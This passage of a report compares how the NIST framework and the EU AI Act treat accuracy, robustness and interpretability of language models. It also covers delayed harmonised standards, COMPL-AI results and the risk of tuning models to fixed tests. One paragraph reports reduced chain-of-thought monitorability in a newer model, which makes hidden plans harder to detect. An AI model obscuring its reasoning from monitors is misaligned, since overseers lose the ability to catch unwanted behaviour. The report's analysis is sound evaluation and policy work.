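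The framework has no heading for factual consistency. The nearest term is accuracy, meaning closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". For the outdated leaflet these could differ, since the regulator's limit is two tablets and the leaflet's is three. A tester who follows the framework still has to decide which limit to treat as correct.

NIST separates explainability (how a system reached a decision) from interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user). It suggests reducing risks to interpretability by giving users a description of why the system made a prediction. The chapter includes no test of whether that description is faithful.

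The AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, and certain systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. A leaflet summariser would probably be covered only if it counted as part of such a product. Under Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

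Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It also requires the instructions to cover robustness as well as accuracy. The table shows roughly where each property falls in the two texts:

| Property | NIST framework | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to ordinary changes | Valid and reliable | Article 15, resilience to errors and faults |
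| Robustness to attacks | Secure and resilient | Article 15, cybersecurity |
| Factual consistency and factuality | Accuracy, under valid and reliable | Article 15, accuracy |
| Interpretability | Explainable and interpretable | Article 13 |

Both texts treat adversarial examples as a security problem. A company could therefore have one team test typos and another test deliberate attacks, although both would be measuring how the same model responds to altered inputs.

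Article 15 gives no number for an "appropriate" level and names no test. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. The vagueness has a practical reason, since no single accuracy level suits both a hiring tool and a medical device. But until someone specifies a level and a test, a provider can't know whether a worst-case accuracy of 79% is enough.

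### Later dates and unfinished standards

Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its reasons included delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

Many systems will not have to comply even then. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A product built on a language model would lose this exemption by switching to a newer model if the switch counts as such a change. The Commission may also limit the duties for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August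 2027 to specify which.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that are supposed to turn the general duties into concrete requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the duty the standard covers.

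According to the Council of the European Union, the first deadline for the standards was April 2025 and the second was August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote also means that comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version, so a flawed measure of robustness could enter the first version even if testers had objected to it.

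Standards work on accuracy and robustness was set back in 2026. Part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" originally covered both properties, and the Serbian standards body ISS closed comments on that draft in January. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency and had no part for accuracy or robustness. The German standards body DIN then recorded new projects for both in *AI trustworthiness framework*, with a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the duties were originally due to apply. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it describes transparency.

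| Duty | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published, and cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | New project from August 2026 |
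| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | New project from August 2026 |

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the quality-management standard is the first to give a presumption of conformity, but only for Article 17. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, and following it does not give a provider the same presumption for accuracy or robustness. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry in late October 2025, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If the accuracy and robustness parts also need a year from enquiry to citation, their drafts must be ready by about December 2026 to meet the first of the new dates.

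Even finished standards may not name a benchmark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers both hiring tools and medical devices can prescribe how to report a test but can hardly prescribe its questions. An international standard under development, ISO/IEC 23282, is more relevant here because it covers evaluation methods for accurate language-processing systems. The published international standards include a series on the robustness of neural networks and a specification on explainability and interpretability.

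The drafting of EU standards for AI has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to make the process more open. This matters for benchmark designers because choices such as whether to count the average or the worst case are partly choices about who bears the risk of a wrong answer.

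### COMPL-AI

Researchers had already tried to connect the Act to existing benchmarks. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's legal requirements into technical ones, collects benchmarks for them, and runs those benchmarks on 12 language models. The suite has about 27 benchmarks, and its structure follows the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

Robustness was relatively easy to match to tests because suitable ones existed. For example, the contrast set for the BoolQ collection of yes-or-no questions about passages tests equivariance, as HELM's contrast sets did. Under resilience, COMPL-AI also includes LLM RuLES, which tests whether a model follows rules. Human agency, another of the seven requirements, had no technical counterpart, which is understandable because whether a pharmacist can overrule a model depends largely on how the pharmacy organises its work.

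Interpretability is harder to match to a benchmark score because Article 13 concerns what a deployer can understand, and benchmarks normally run without deployers. A tester could measure calibration instead, which would help a pharmacist decide how far to trust an answer but would not show why the model gave it. A study with real users would fit the wording of Article 13 better. For example, recruiters could read a hiring tool's output and then predict how it would treat other applicants. But Jacovi and Goldberg argued that even useful explanations can be unfaithful, so the tester would also need to change a concept such as gender and check whether the stated reasons reflect its effect.

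*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) summarizes the COMPL-AI results as showing that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act's requirements, which is too strong as a legal conclusion. Article 15 has no pass mark, and its duties apply to a system with a particular use, while COMPL-AI tested general models. The COMPL-AI researchers more cautiously reported critical shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks, and noted that providers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators information that is not public. Their results are most useful for identifying duties that still lack a good test.

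### What outsiders can check in developers' reports

Developers describe the testing of a new model in a system card, a document they publish with the model. Where no law requires a particular test, they decide which properties to score and how. To repeat a result, an outsider needs the test items, the scoring rules and access to the same version of the model.

Results that outsiders can repeat are easiest to get for short factual questions. SimpleQA's questions are public, so anyone can rerun OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini for as long as both models are available. On FACTS Grounding, outsiders can repeat only the public half of the test. To repeat a robustness result, they need to know the benchmark, the number of wordings used, and whether the developer reported the average or the worst case.

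Results about a model's reasoning are the hardest to check. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A decrease makes it harder to catch hidden influences or unwanted plans by reading that text. It does not prove that the reasoning has become false, since a model may write down less of it. Outsiders can test this only if they can read the full reasoning instead of a summary.

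Such figures are also hard to compare between companies. Young found that disclosure rates depend heavily on the scoring method, so two developers could report very different rates for equally open models. Comparing one developer's old and new models is more informative, provided the developer used the same prompts and monitor for both.

### Required tests and the risk of tuning

The case for a common test is clearest when providers can choose their own measure. In the invented example above, each of the three models came first on a different measure of robustness, so each provider could advertise only the measure that favoured its model. All three figures would be true, but a buyer could not compare them. A required test would give the buyer one comparable figure for each model. It would also stop a provider from dropping the test when its latest model does worse.

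The objection is that developers would tune their models to the test, which they could do without cheating. Suppose a regulator sets a pass mark of 82% on a fixed set of 500 questions, and a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%. Each version has about a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be about 79%. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still grow with each version the developer tried.

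Developers can also train models on the particular changes a test makes. If the required test swaps letters at random, they can train on random swaps, and their models will handle them better. Patients' photographs may contain quite different errors, in which case the score would rise faster than the robustness it is meant to measure.

A regulator can reduce both problems by keeping the same method and replacing the questions each round. The rules would set the kinds of change, the number of versions, the scoring and the required margin of error. An independent body would write the new questions and allow one attempt per released model. To compare rounds, it would rerun an older model on the new questions, as with the twin tests for contamination. This would cost more than reusing one test, because experts would have to check every new set of answers.

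Keeping the questions secret also makes problems with them harder to find. Researchers found the faulty answers in bAbI and the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic because they could examine the items. An independent body could allow the same scrutiny by publishing each set after its round ends, but that would be too late to prevent a wrong result in that round.

Requiring developers to report results from a common method is easier to defend than setting a general pass mark. Developers would still have a reason to tune their models to the test, since buyers would compare the results, but a useful model would no longer be kept off the market for just missing an arbitrary threshold. Pass marks make more sense for specific failures that a sector has already agreed are unacceptable, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Pharmacists and medicines regulators are better placed to set the limit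 for dosing errors than the drafters of a standard for every sector.
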